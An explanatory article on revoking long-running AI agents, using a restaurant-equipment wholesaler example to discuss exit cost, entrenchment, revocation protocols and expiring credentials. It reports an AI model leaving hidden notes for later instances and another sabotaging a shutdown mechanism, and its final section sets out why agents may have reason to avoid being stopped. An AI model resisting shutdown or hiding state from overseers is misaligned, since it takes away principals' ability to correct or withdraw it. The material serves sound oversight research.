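# Revoking long-running autonomous AI deployments: withdrawal, dependence and entrenchment

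## Long-running AI agents and what it means to revoke one

Revoking an AI deployment means ending a delegation. The AI system stops work on a task and loses its authority to act, and the task passes to someone else or is no longer done. Revocation matters most for long-horizon deployments, in which a person or organisation has an AI agent work on something for days, months or years and lets it take most steps without human approval. Starting such a deployment takes a contract and some passwords, but ending it may take much more, because while the agent works, the people who used to do the job move on, commitments accumulate in the organisation's name, and knowledge of the current state of the work builds up in the agent's files.

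An AI agent is a program that can take actions as well as answer questions. Most agents today consist of a large language model (a neural network that learned from vast amounts of text to predict how a text continues) and software that lets the model browse, run code, send messages or move money, and that feeds the results back to it until the job is done. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, the economists Hadfield and Koh (2025) describe agents that take a general instruction, then make and carry out complex plans, which can include entering into transactions. Their example, borrowed from the entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman, is an instruction to make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months with a budget of $100,000. Such an instruction sets a goal and a budget but leaves almost everything else open. Hadfield and Koh compare the difficulty of specifying an AI system's goals to the incompleteness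 of contracts. This comparison explains much of the interest in revocation, because people who can't specify everything in advance need to be able to change course later.

The principal is the person or body that delegates the task and holds the right to withdraw it. The operator runs the agent day to day for the principal, and the supplier is the company that provides the model or the whole agent. Suppose a wholesaler of restaurant equipment has five employees who buy €1 million of goods a month. The board gives an AI agent a 24-month mandate to choose where to buy, place orders and pay invoices. The wholesaler, acting through its board, is the principal. Two of the five buyers stay on as the operator, setting spending limits and answering the agent's questions, and the other three take different jobs in the firm. The supplier is the AI company that hosts the model, while the firms that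 sell the wholesaler its pans and ovens are its vendors.

### How long a task agents can handle

The usual yardstick comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in the working time of a human expert, at which the model should succeed half the time. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks against the clock, lets the AI agent try each task six times, and fits a logistic curve, which can take the form

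$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a-b\ln t)}}$$

where $t$ is the human time and $a$ and $b$ are numbers estimated for each model. The horizon is the $t$ at which $P$ equals one half, so $t_{50}=e^{a/b}$.

Lee (2026) recounts in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that horizons on this measure grew from about 4 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, to about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 of February 2026. METR's confidence interval for the later figure ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, leaving too few harder ones to establish an upper limit. On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. METR (2026) had explained in March that some 230 tasks had to cover lengths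 from one second to more than 20 hours, with none over 30 hours, and that the resulting uncertainty was often a factor of two in both directions. For recent models, fitting a different but reasonable curve could also lower the 50% horizon by up to 35%.

METR published an update on 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR's new task suite contains tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones did, as well as more open-ended work, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report from the news site The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly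 every 3.6 months.

The growth rate of AI time horizons seems more certain than their level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis while accounting for uncertainty in the human completion times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way. An estimated horizon of a 40-hour week could therefore be anywhere from about 17 to about 92 hours. The scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI systems, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

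Inside companies the numbers are lower. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports OpenAI's own assessment that by October 2026 its agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human intervention, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks of four to eight hours, up from 13%. If the 50% point is near two to four hours, it is about a tenth of a working week. The two measures are not directly comparable, because OpenAI's tasks draw on much more context and its count excludes jobs where a person stepped in, but Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that the gap is real and growing. The gap may partly reflect what METR's tasks leave out. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* cites METR's own list of differences between its original tasks and ordinary work, which says that the tasks involve no other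 agents, rarely require economising on a scarce resource, and rarely punish a mistake. The wholesaler's agent would face vendors that bargain, a fixed budget, and errors that cost money at once.

METR's time horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, and METR warns against reading it as the length of time an agent can keep working. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Evidence of how long agents actually run comes from scattered reports. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* repeats Anthropic's claim from late 2025 that its Claude model could work alone for more than 30 hours. Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes* describes a Minecraft run of 141 hours, or just under six days. The model got further than any other AI system had, then lost its equipment to an explosion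 and did little for hours but grow potatoes.

A 24-month mandate is still quite feasible, because a long deployment need not be one long task. METR would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Most of what the wholesaler's agent does is like this: at 40 orders per working day it places about 20,000 in two years, each of them short. A few jobs, such as renegotiating terms with a dozen vendors whose offers depend on one another, are long in METR's sense. So a short horizon does not keep the deployment short. It affects how often something goes wrong in it, and volume does the rest. Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, write the chance of at least one irreversible loss in $N$ actions, each with probability $p$, as $1-(1-p)^N$. With $p$ at one in 10,000 and $N$ at 20,000, the chance is about 86%. (The formula assumes independent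 errors. Errors with a common cause come in clusters, which lowers the chance of having any and makes the bad case worse.)

### What a long task requires

An agent that had to wait for a signature on each of 20,000 orders would save the wholesaler little. The wholesaler therefore gives it standing permissions: a login to the ordering system, a bank mandate with a monthly limit, and perhaps the power to sign contracts up to a certain sum. These stay valid at all hours, even when the agent is not running.

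The agent also needs memory. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, and each new session starts without the text of the last one. The agent therefore keeps notes, in files or a database, on details such as which vendor promised a discount and which one delivers late every August. After a year, those notes may be the only place the wholesaler's purchasing knowledge exists. They can also contain things nobody asked for. Hadfield and Koh mention a safety test at Anthropic in which Claude, when it expected its memory to be wiped, tried to leave hidden notes for later instances of itself.

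The agent will probably also delegate parts of its work. In *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind argue that delegation assigns authority and responsibility as well as dividing up a task. They discuss chains of delegation in which agent A instructs B and B instructs C. The wholesaler's agent might start one sub-agent to match invoices with deliveries and another to chase late shipments, each with a share of its permissions. Tomašev and colleagues also classify delegated tasks by duration, but their scale extends only to processes of days or weeks, well short of two years.

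Revoking a long-running agent is awkward because no single running program is "the agent" over 24 months. Sessions and sub-agents start and end, and the supplier swaps in newer models. The permissions, notes and instructions persist, and the next session starts from them.

### Four acts under one word

A board that votes to "revoke the agent" could mean any of four things.

Revoking a long-running agent could mean stopping all its sessions. The operator can perhaps do this in a minute, but payments that the agent has scheduled at the bank for Friday will still go out.

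Revoking the agent could mean ending its authority. The wholesaler would tell its vendors and cancel the agent's logins, bank mandate and signing power. The agent could still run and draft orders, but no one would accept them. Stopping an agent does not necessarily end its authority, because its credentials can stay valid for months and remain available to whoever restarts it.

Undoing an agent's effects takes separate work, such as returning ovens, recovering overpayments and getting out of contracts. Halting the program or cancelling its password doesn't bring any money back, and some effects can't be undone, for instance when a small vendor went out of business after the agent dropped it.

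The wholesaler also has to replace the agent, because someone has to buy the pans next week. It can call back its former buyers, hire new ones, bring in a second system, or stop selling a product line. Replacement is usually the slow part of revocation, and it conflicts with the other parts. If the board stops the agent before a replacement is ready, shelves run empty, but if it waits, an agent it no longer trusts keeps its authority for weeks or months.

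In the strict sense, revoking an agent means stopping it, ending its authority, and either passing on or dropping its task. It does not include undoing the agent's past effects, just as a homeowner who dismisses a builder has ended the job even if the crooked wall still stands.

### Exit cost and entrenchment

Revocability is the degree to which a principal can revoke an agent quickly, cheaply and completely. Exit time, $T$, runs from the decision to withdraw until the work no longer depends on the agent. Exit cost, $K$, is what the principal must still pay or lose to reach that point. For the wholesaler, it includes new buyers' salaries while they learn, cancellation fees, and sales lost to late orders. It excludes what the firm spent on installing the agent, say €90,000, because the firm can't recover that money whether or not it keeps the agent. The completeness of a withdrawal depends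 on residual authority, meaning the permissions, scheduled work and pending transactions through which a stopped agent can still cause effects.

Exit time and exit cost do not always rank two deployments in the same order. A principal might be able to leave one service within an hour at a cost of half a year's profit, while leaving another takes a month and costs almost nothing. Which is more revocable depends on whether the principal is more worried about a sudden disaster or gradual losses.

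All of them can change while the deployment runs, so the exit cost is best written as a function of time, $K(t)$. Entrenchment is growth in $K(t)$, or in resistance to withdrawal, that the deployment itself causes. If leaving becomes more expensive because the wholesaler's buyers have forgotten the vendors' names, that is entrenchment. A rise in the wages of professional buyers across the whole industry would also make leaving more expensive, but the deployment would not have caused it.

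The principal withdraws at time $t$ only if

$$L(t) > K(t)$$

where $L(t)$ is the expected loss from continuing: how much worse off the principal expects to be over the rest of the mandate with the agent than with the fallback, that is, the people or second system that could take over.

If someone at the wholesaler suspects, with a probability of one half, that a fault is making the agent pay 4% too much, or €40,000 a month, the expected loss is €20,000 a month. In month 3, with 21 months to go, the expected loss from keeping the agent, $L$, is €420,000. The former buyers still work at the firm and the cost of withdrawal, $K$, is only €60,000, so the firm withdraws the agent. If the same suspicion arises in month 15, with nine months to go, $L$ is €180,000. By then $K$ has risen to €250,000, because two of the former buyers have left and the agent has signed contracts with cancellation fees.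 Withdrawal would now cost more than the expected loss, so the firm keeps the agent even though it thinks there is a one-in-two chance that the agent is overpaying.

In this example, the board would also have to be much more certain of the fault to justify leaving later. In month 3, a 7% probability is enough (€60,000 divided by €840,000), but in month 15 it takes 69%. Part of that increase occurs because there is less time left in which to lose money. If the exit cost had stayed at €60,000, a 17% probability would have been enough in month 15. The rest of the increase, from 17% to 69%, is due to entrenchment.

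Exit time makes it worse. If the new buyers need three months and the agent keeps buying in the meantime, the firm can avoid only the last six months of overpayment, at most €240,000. That is less than the exit cost, so even proof of the fault would not make it worth leaving. (With a fault that could ruin the firm, $L$ would be of another order and the answer would change.)

The rule gives only a necessary condition. A principal that expects to know more next month may have reason to wait even when $L$ exceeds $K$. The rule also works only if someone at the wholesaler can estimate $L$ and $K$.

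### Formal and real authority

The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole separated the right to decide from effective control over decisions in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997). They called the right formal authority and the control real authority. In their model a principal and a subordinate each try to find out which of several projects is worth doing. The principal succeeds with probability $E$, the subordinate with probability $e$. A principal who knows the answer picks the project herself. If only the subordinate knows, she approves what he proposes, and she is right to, because a proposal from someone whose interests partly match hers beats a blind choice. The subordinate therefore decides in fact with probability

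$$(1-E)\,e$$

although he has no right to decide anything.

In the wholesaler's first month, the board and its buyers know the market well. If $E$ is 0.6 and the agent's $e$ is 0.8, the agent has real authority over 32% of decisions. After they have left purchasing to the agent for a year and a half, $E$ may be 0.1. With $e$ at 0.9, the agent's share is then 81%, even though its mandate has not changed. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, applies the distinction to AI systems that advise managers, and argues that a system that draws up the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even when managers still give final approval.

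The same process can affect the decision to withdraw. To compare $L$ with $K$, the board needs to know what other vendors would charge, which contracts carry fees for early exit and how long new buyers would take to learn the job. By month 15 most of this information is in the agent's notes, so the board asks the operator, who asks the agent. Even if the agent answers honestly, the board is approving a judgement it cannot check.

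A right to withdraw can also become unusable even when the principal is well informed. The board may know exactly how much the agent overpays but be unable to act because it has nobody left who can buy ovens. An audit can remedy a lack of knowledge, but a lack of means requires a standby team, and a contract clause allowing the principal to terminate at any time provides neither. Shu and Wei expect human oversight to become formal rather than substantive as organisations send more decisions through AI systems. This is a conjecture, since they derive it from their own model without data, but Aghion and Tirole's reasoning makes it plausible.

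### Reversibility, corrigibility and oversight

Reversibility is a property of single actions. A draft email is reversible, a bank transfer mostly is not, and Shu and Wei define irreversible decisions as those with a large expected cost of reversal. Revocability is a property of the whole arrangement, and it doesn't depend only on whether the agent's actions are reversible. The wholesaler's agent could make only final payments and still be easy to revoke, if five experienced buyers were ready to take over tomorrow. Or it could only maintain a stock forecast, in which anyone may overwrite any cell, and be very hard to revoke because no one else understands the forecast any longer.

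Corrigibility is an agent's disposition to accept correction or shutdown by its principal and not to hinder it. Hadfield and Koh cite tests in which models did hinder it, including one in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism. Such resistance raises exit costs. But even a perfectly corrigible agent, which stops when told and leaves clear handover notes, would leave the wholesaler with the same missing buyers and cancellation fees. A principal can often revoke an agent that resists, provided that someone else controls the bank account.

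Human oversight means people watch or approve what the agent does while it works. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, it keeps $E$ high, which helps the principal notice when withdrawal is due. But it does little to give the principal the means to withdraw the agent. An employee may sign off every one of the 20,000 payments without knowing how to choose a vendor. A deployment that no one watches could still be highly revocable if a second system were always ready to take over and the mandate lapsed every month unless the board renewed it.

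### Where the definitions strain

Suppose a wholesaler's agent has signed a two-year supply contract for refrigerators, and in month 6 the board stops the agent, cancels its permissions and brings back the human buyers. The wholesaler still has to take the refrigerators, but the deployment is over, because revocation doesn't require undoing the agent's past effects. Whether the contract counts toward the exit cost, $K$, depends on its terms. If the wholesaler owes the same sum with or without the agent, the contract doesn't affect the comparison between continuing and leaving, however bad the deal was. $K$ includes only costs that the withdrawal itself triggers, such as a fee that falls due because the human buyers can't use the vendor's automated ordering system. But if the agent left behind a standing order that renews and enlarges itself each quarter, that order is residual authority,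 and the withdrawal is incomplete as long as it runs.

A harder case is replacing the agent with a near copy. The board instructs the operator to get rid of the agent, and the operator shuts it down and the next morning starts the supplier's newer model with the same notes, bank mandate and instructions. The wholesaler depends on the supplier exactly as before, and its exit cost is unchanged. Revocation, as defined, requires the authority to lapse and the task to pass to someone else. Here both carry over to the new model, so this is better described as an update. That might be all the board wanted, if its complaint was about a defect of the older model. If the complaint was about dependence, or about something the supplier builds into all its models, the swap does not resolve it.

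Park gives a way to make that last point exact. Suppliers train their models toward values such as safety and honesty, a process called alignment, and customers can adjust only what lies downstream of that training, such as prompts and workflows. Suppose that under neutral wording a model recommends option B with probability $p_0$, where $p_0$ is at least one half. Park assumes that the supplier's training allows the customer to shift the model's recommendations only by a limited amount $\kappa$, which he measures as a statistical distance between the old and new probabilities. To bring the model round to option A, the customer needs at least

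$$\kappa \ge -\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\bigl(4p_0(1-p_0)\bigr)$$

This comes to 0.51 when $p_0$ is 0.90, 1.61 at 0.99 and 2.76 at 0.999. The firmer the default, the less any instruction can change it. Park compared versions of Meta's openly available Llama model before and after alignment training, in 20 decision scenarios, and found the trained version much less able to change its recommendation when the circumstances gave good reason to. His scenarios concern advice to managers, not purchasing, and they don't show how similar two successive models from one supplier are. Still, if the wholesaler objects to a preference of this kind, a fresh copy that went through the same training will probably have it too.

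Sometimes nobody can stop the software. Tornado Cash is a service on the Ethereum blockchain that mixes users' cryptocurrency deposits so that outsiders cannot trace who paid whom. It runs on smart contracts, which are programs stored on the blockchain that run automatically when called. In 2020 its developers gave up their power to alter the central contracts, and after that no one could change, pause or remove them. The US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash in 2022, after North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen funds. Six users sued, and in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024) the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit ruled in their favour. The sanctions law lets the government block the property of foreign persons, but the court held that the immutable contracts could not be owned, and so were not property, because no one could control them or keep others from using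 them. The court also observed that anyone with an internet connection could still use the contracts while the sanctions were in force.

On the definitions above, exit time and exit cost are both infinite here, but this is not entrenchment. The developers deliberately made $K(t)$ infinite in one step, instead of it rising gradually with use, so that users would not have to trust them or anyone else. They also gave up formal and real authority at the same time, so this is not a case of formal authority lasting longer than real authority. Because no one now holds a right to withdraw, there is strictly speaking no principal and no delegation to revoke.

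An AI agent as a whole is unlikely to reach a point where nobody can stop it. A large model needs servers that somebody pays for, so somebody can cut it off, even if only the supplier and not the principal. But parts of a deployment can easily reach that point. If a wholesaler's agent locks €200,000 into an immutable smart contract that pays a vendor each time a delivery scanner records a pallet, the board can stop the agent and cancel all its permissions, but the payments will continue until the money runs out or the deliveries stop.

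## Ending a running agent's authority

Suppose the board decides in month 15 to revoke the purchasing agent, and the operator shuts down every session the same day. This does not yet change anything at the bank or the vendors, which still hold logins, messages and orders that the agent issued in the wholesaler's name.

### What outlives the program

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) lists the things that can preserve an agent's authority after its program is gone. Most have a counterpart in the wholesaler's purchasing.

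| What is left | Example at the wholesaler | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials | A login token that the agent passed to a sub-agent | The issuer cancels the token and everything derived from it, or it expires |
| Sub-agents | An invoice-matching agent on another company's server | The host stops it |
| Queued messages | An order waiting in a vendor's inbox for Monday | The vendor's system refuses it |
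| Timers | A job that reorders frying pans every month | Someone finds the job and disables it |
| Reservations | Ovens that a vendor is holding until the firm confirms | The vendor releases them |
| Accepted orders | A signed order for 200 stockpots | Delivery, or a cancellation that the vendor agrees to |

The accepted order is a past effect. Everything else in the table is residual authority.

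Stopping the agent can even start new work. Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, gives the example of a program that begins a task when the agent's regular signal stops. At the wholesaler, this could be a stock program that places emergency orders with an expensive vendor after two hours of silence. Someone has to disable that program before stopping the agent. Lu recommends keeping a running record of everything the agent starts, delegates or schedules, with the permissions it used, where the agent can't edit it. At shutdown, a controller works through the record, and a separate verifier then checks for running processes, pending tasks and remaining access. If the record has gaps, the operator may have to interrupt unrelated work to be sure of stopping whatever the record missed.

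The stop button in the agent's software may not do all this. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, found that none of six widely used open-source agent frameworks fully provided the guarantee that their stop controls imply.

Deleting the agent would leave the wholesaler without the records it needs to find the frying-pan job. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) separates four states, registered, active, suspended and retired, so that nobody confuses revoking an agent with erasing it.

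### From the decision to the last effect

*Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) divides revocation into six stages: the issuer records the revocation, a transmitter queues it, the network confirms delivery, a receiver stores it, every gateway enforces it, and the revoked authority has no further effect. A gateway here is a program that checks an agent's permission before passing its request to a tool. Many systems report success at one of the first four stages.

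Liu and colleagues tested how reliable such a report is on 16 rented servers. Two receivers each passed revocations to four gateways, and the experimenters cut the link between one receiver and its gateways. Both receivers confirmed and stored the revocation, but 112 of 225 calls still went through and changed a file or a database. This happened in each of 30 repetitions and again on a second set of servers. The proportion doesn't generalize beyond the experiment, because the design assigned exactly 112 calls to the gateways that were cut off. But the result does show that a receiver can store a revocation that its gateways have never received. In a further test with a live agent, the gateways refused all 31 later calls when the revocation reached them. When it did not, they let through 344 calls, 145 of which had effects.

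Enforcement at every gateway may still not be enough. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Does Authorization End?*, examined Kafka, a system that companies use to pass streams of records between programs. After every server in the test had deleted a permission, a request that had already passed its permission check could still write its record. Santos-Grueiro added a gate that blocks new uses of the permission and reports that revocation is complete only when earlier requests have finished. The gate worked for the type of write studied, in a test deployment with a fixed set of servers. The paper uses the term "effect frontier" for the last point at which anyone can still prevent an effect. For the wholesaler's orders, that point comes when a vendor's system accepts them, so a block that acts only on the wholesaler's own servers can come too late.

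### Three successful steps and forty ovens

In Zhu and Wang's central example, every step of a shutdown succeeds, but an effect still follows. A version set at the wholesaler involves an ordering service, here called the order desk, which runs on another company's servers. The order desk buys stock under the board's purchasing mandate and spare parts under a separate mandate from the repairs department. On Thursday the purchasing agent has a vendor reserve 40 ovens at €1,500 each. The agent also puts a message in the order desk's queue, instructing it to confirm the reservation on Monday.

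On Friday the board revokes the agent. The operator sends a cancellation request and receives an acknowledgement. The wholesaler's identity system cancels the agent's login token, and the agent's process exits. On Monday the order desk takes the message from its queue and confirms the reservation, so the firm owes €60,000.

Friday's reports were all true. The acknowledgement meant that the order desk had received a request to cancel, but under the common agent protocols such a request is only an attempt and may fail. Cancelling the token prevented new logins, but the queue had accepted the message a day earlier. The process exit showed only that one program on one machine had ended.

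Shutting down the order desk as well would prevent the oven purchase, but it would also delay the spare parts, which the repairs department has valid permission to order. If the order desk keeps running, it might confirm the ovens with the repairs department's login, and the withdrawn mandate would stay in effect through that login. A sound method has to block the oven purchase and let the spare parts order through.

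### Zhu and Wang's protocol

The protocol begins with the root, the original grant from which all later permissions derive. Here the root is the board's purchasing mandate. A ledger gives each root a version number, and the operator revokes a root by marking its current version as retired. The same entry freezes a list of the systems involved and the messages still in transit. After that, no one can obtain, pass on or enlarge a permission under the retired version. Permissions the agent granted earlier still work, so retiring the root is only the first step.

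Each provider then records a barrier as an entry in its own log. A provider is any outside system that can make a request take effect, such as the bank, a vendor's ordering system or the order desk. If the provider accepted an order under the old mandate before the barrier, the order stands and the provider issues a receipt for it. The provider refuses any order under the old mandate that arrives after the barrier. If the board retires the mandate at 17:00 and a vendor records its barrier at 17:40, an order that the vendor accepts at 17:20 is valid. The protocol allows this gap because no one can switch off many companies' systems at the same instant, but it ensures that the 17:20 order appears on a list.

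Messages in transit need an account of their own. The agent's server may report an empty outbox while the vendor reports an empty inbox, and both can be right if an order is travelling between them. Every message between systems therefore carries a unique identifier and must come to exactly one recorded end: the recipient accepts it, a barrier refuses it, or it expires. Let $T$ be the set of messages under the old mandate that the ledger froze when the board retired it, $S$ the set that the providers report as sent, and $E$ the set with a recorded end. The protocol requires

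$$S = T = E$$

It compares the messages themselves and not their number, because one lost message and one duplicate would leave the totals equal.

Work that has independent authorisation may continue after a mandate is withdrawn. For each task, the system records every minimal set of mandates that would be sufficient, and which of these sets the task used. Suppose $P$ is the purchasing mandate, $D$ is the repairs department's and $F$ is one from finance. Either $P$ or $D$ would have been enough for a box of oven gaskets, so its sets are $\{P\}$ and $\{D\}$. If the agent ordered the gaskets under $P$, the order can continue only after a fresh check under $D$, in a single step that replaces $P$ with $D$ and leaves the goods and the amount unchanged. A €120,000 cold store that needed both purchasing and finance has only the set $\{P,F\}$, so its order ends when $P$ is withdrawn. The 40 ovens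 have only $\{P\}$. The order desk therefore keeps running and the spare parts go out, but the vendor's barrier blocks Monday's confirmation of the ovens.

Finally, a checker independent of the operator examines the evidence and returns one of three verdicts. "Quiescent" means all barriers are up, every leftover has a recorded end or a different mandate, and the retired mandate can produce nothing new. Accepted orders stay in place even after this verdict. "Not quiescent" means the checker has found something specific that is still open, such as the monthly job for frying pans. "Indeterminate" means evidence is missing or contradictory. If a vendor doesn't answer for a month, the verdict is still indeterminate, because the protocol never counts a timeout as success.

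### What the tests and the proof establish

Zhu and Wang built a program with a ledger and barriers and ran it through 17 cases, all of which ended as they had specified. In the most informative cases, a worker process scheduled an action, acknowledged a cancellation, and then submitted the action anyway. The action took effect in two cases with cancellation alone and in one where the root was retired but no barrier was up. In two cases with the root retired and a barrier up, the barrier refused the action, and it did so again after a restart and when a second program started with an outdated copy of the ledger. Retiring the root kept the problem from growing, but only the barrier stopped an action already on its way.

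A separately written checker agreed with the program on all 17 cases. It also rejected all 44 records that Zhu and Wang had deliberately corrupted. They had recalculated the checksums in these records, so the checker could detect the corruption only from the events the records described. All the tests ran locally with harmless dummy actions and involved no bank, vendor or cloud service. They are good evidence that the program follows its own rules, but it is still unknown whether real vendors could or would put up such barriers.

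The guarantee comes from a mathematical proof that depends on nine assumptions. The hardest to satisfy in a long deployment is probably that the frozen list includes every route by which the old mandate could take effect. Suppose the agent has opened accounts with 31 vendors over 15 months, but one was never added to the list. If the other 30 supplied perfect evidence, the checker would return "quiescent" even though the missing vendor could still accept an order. This would not contradict the proof, which applies only when the list is complete. If no one has kept the list up to date, the firm has to reconstruct it from the agent's notes, which gets harder with every account the agent opens. Residual authority can therefore be a source of entrenchment too.

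Some vendors will offer neither a barrier nor a way to look up pending orders. Zhu and Wang prove that certainty is impossible in this case. Consider two situations. In one, the vendor has nothing pending. In the other, the vendor's system holds a delayed instruction that will place an order next week. By assumption, everything an outsider can observe is the same in both, so a checker must declare the mandate quiescent with the same probability $q$ in both. It is then wrong with probability $q$ in the second situation, and in the first it withholds a correct certificate with probability $1-q$. Since

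$$q + (1-q) = 1$$

no checker can make both errors rare, however clever it is. Only better evidence or control at the vendor helps, such as a reliable query, a barrier or an enforced expiry date. Liu and colleagues give a similar proof for any checker whose evidence ends at the point where a receiver stores the revocation.

The wholesaler can still limit the damage through a provider that does cooperate, such as its bank. If the bank refuses every payment under the old mandate, the uncooperative vendor may still accept an order, and the wholesaler may owe money for it, but a person will see the invoice before any money leaves.

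### Permissions that expire

Authority with an expiry date can end even if no revocation message arrives. The computer scientists Cary Gray and David Cheriton proposed leases in 1989 for computers that keep local copies of files from a shared server. A lease is a right that lapses after a fixed term unless its holder renews it. If the server has to change a file but can't reach a computer that holds a copy, it can wait for that computer's lease to run out.

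Deochake (2026), in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, adapts this to agents that start sub-agents. In the recommended setting, a parent agent signs a short message, called a heartbeat, every 10 seconds. A sub-agent must present a recent heartbeat each time it identifies itself to a tool, and the tool's gatekeeper checks the signature and compares the heartbeat's age with its own clock. When the operator stops the parent, the heartbeats stop, and all its sub-agents soon lose access. If $h$ is the interval between heartbeats, $w$ the maximum age that the gatekeeper accepts and $\varepsilon$ the error between the clocks, a sub-agent can continue for at most

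$$w + h + \varepsilon$$

If $w$ is 30 seconds and the clocks are accurate, this is 40 seconds. Deochake compares it with access tokens that can remain valid for an hour under OAuth, a common standard for granting programs access to online services.

Deochake tested five sub-agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. With ordinary tokens, they made 175 tool calls in the 45 seconds observed after the parent's shutdown. With heartbeats and a 20-second limit, they made 48 calls in 12 seconds and none after that. The rate was about four calls a second in both cases, so heartbeats reduced the total only by ending the calls sooner. At that rate, a token with an hour left would allow about 14,000 calls.

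The method depends on accurate clocks and secure keys. If the gatekeeper's clock is 30 seconds slow, the 40 seconds become 70. A thief who copies the parent's signing key can produce heartbeats until someone tells every gatekeeper to reject that key. Gatekeepers also shut out authorized sub-agents when heartbeats get lost. In a simulation in which 10% of heartbeats went missing, gatekeepers wrongly refused 0.15% of requests with a 30-second limit and 1.11% with a 10-second limit. The wholesaler therefore has to choose between faster revocation and fewer interruptions to legitimate work.

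Leases and heartbeats can't recall work that a provider has already accepted. If the vendor accepted the oven order at 16:59 and the last heartbeat expired at 17:01, the ovens will still arrive. Expiry also doesn't detect faults, so someone has to decide that the parent should stop. If the parent keeps running, because nobody noticed the problem or because it resists shutdown, its heartbeats keep every sub-agent authorised. A mandate that lapses unless the board renews it would apply the same principle of expiry over months.

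### Compensation and rollback

Effects that have already happened call for actions that offset them. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem set out the standard scheme in *Sagas* (1987), for database operations that take too long to treat as a single unit. A saga is a sequence of steps $T_1, T_2, \dots, T_n$, in which each step that may need undoing has a compensating step $C_i$. If the sequence breaks off after step $k$, the system runs the compensations in reverse:

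$$T_1, \dots, T_k, C_k, \dots, C_1$$

Suppose the agent has reserved ovens, booked a truck and paid a deposit. On cancellation, the firm would recover the deposit, cancel the truck and release the ovens.

Compensation rarely restores the earlier state in full. The vendor may keep part of the deposit, and the truck company may charge a fee. Compensation also needs its own permission, so Zhu and Wang treat it as a separate authorised task. If the board cancels every login on Friday and does nothing else, there may be nobody who can request the refund on Monday. The board should therefore give a person or another system narrow permission to cancel and return goods before it withdraws the broad mandate. Santos-Grueiro adds that compensation can't erase a violation of an application's rules, so control has to act before the effect frontier. How much these limits matter depends on the effect. A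 vendor may take back unwanted frying pans for a small fee, but a payment to a fraudster probably can't be recovered.

Rolling back software can also increase losses. On 1 August 2012, the American brokerage Knight Capital began using new code to send stock orders to the market, but had installed it on only seven of its eight servers. According to an October 2013 order against the firm by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a signal meant for the new code activated a disused function on the eighth server, which began sending out a flood of orders. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked correctly. Incoming orders then activated the old function on those servers too. In about 45 minutes, Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, and the firm lost over $460 million.

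Knight used conventional software, not an AI agent, but the same mistake could be made with an agent. The old code had been harmless until incoming orders carried the signal that activated it, as some did that morning. If the wholesaler restored its agent from a month-old backup, the agent's notes would lack four weeks of orders, and it might place them all again. The SEC also found that Knight lacked adequate controls at the last point before its orders went to the market. A block there would have stopped the erroneous orders whichever version of the code each server was running.

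## Why an agent with a long task may have reason to avoid being stopped

Some ways of ending an agent's authority, such as heartbeats, work only if the agent does not resist shutdown. AI safety researchers have argued since the 2000s that many agents would have reason to avoid shutdown, even if nobody designed them to want to survive and their task is harmless, such as buying frying pans.

### Staying on as a means to an end

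Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that AI systems with harmless goals can still do harm, because advanced systems of any design will have certain tendencies unless someone explicitly counteracts them. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to win chess games. The robot can't win games if it is unplugged, so staying plugged in serves its goal. This weakens roboticists' common reassurance that they can always unplug a machine. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reports that some audience members at his lectures angrily disputed this reasoning.

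Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the idea its usual name, instrumental convergence. Some intermediate aims would raise an agent's chance of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Self-preservation is the first he lists.

Suppose the wholesaler's agent has the goal of keeping purchasing costs as low as possible over the 24 months. The argument that it has reason to avoid shutdown then needs five premises:

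1. The agent chooses its actions by how well they serve its goal.
2. The goal depends partly on things that have not happened yet.
3. The agent expects those things to go better if it keeps running than if someone stops it.
4. The agent knows that people could stop it, and it can do something to make this less likely.
5. Nothing else the agent aims at outweighs the gain.

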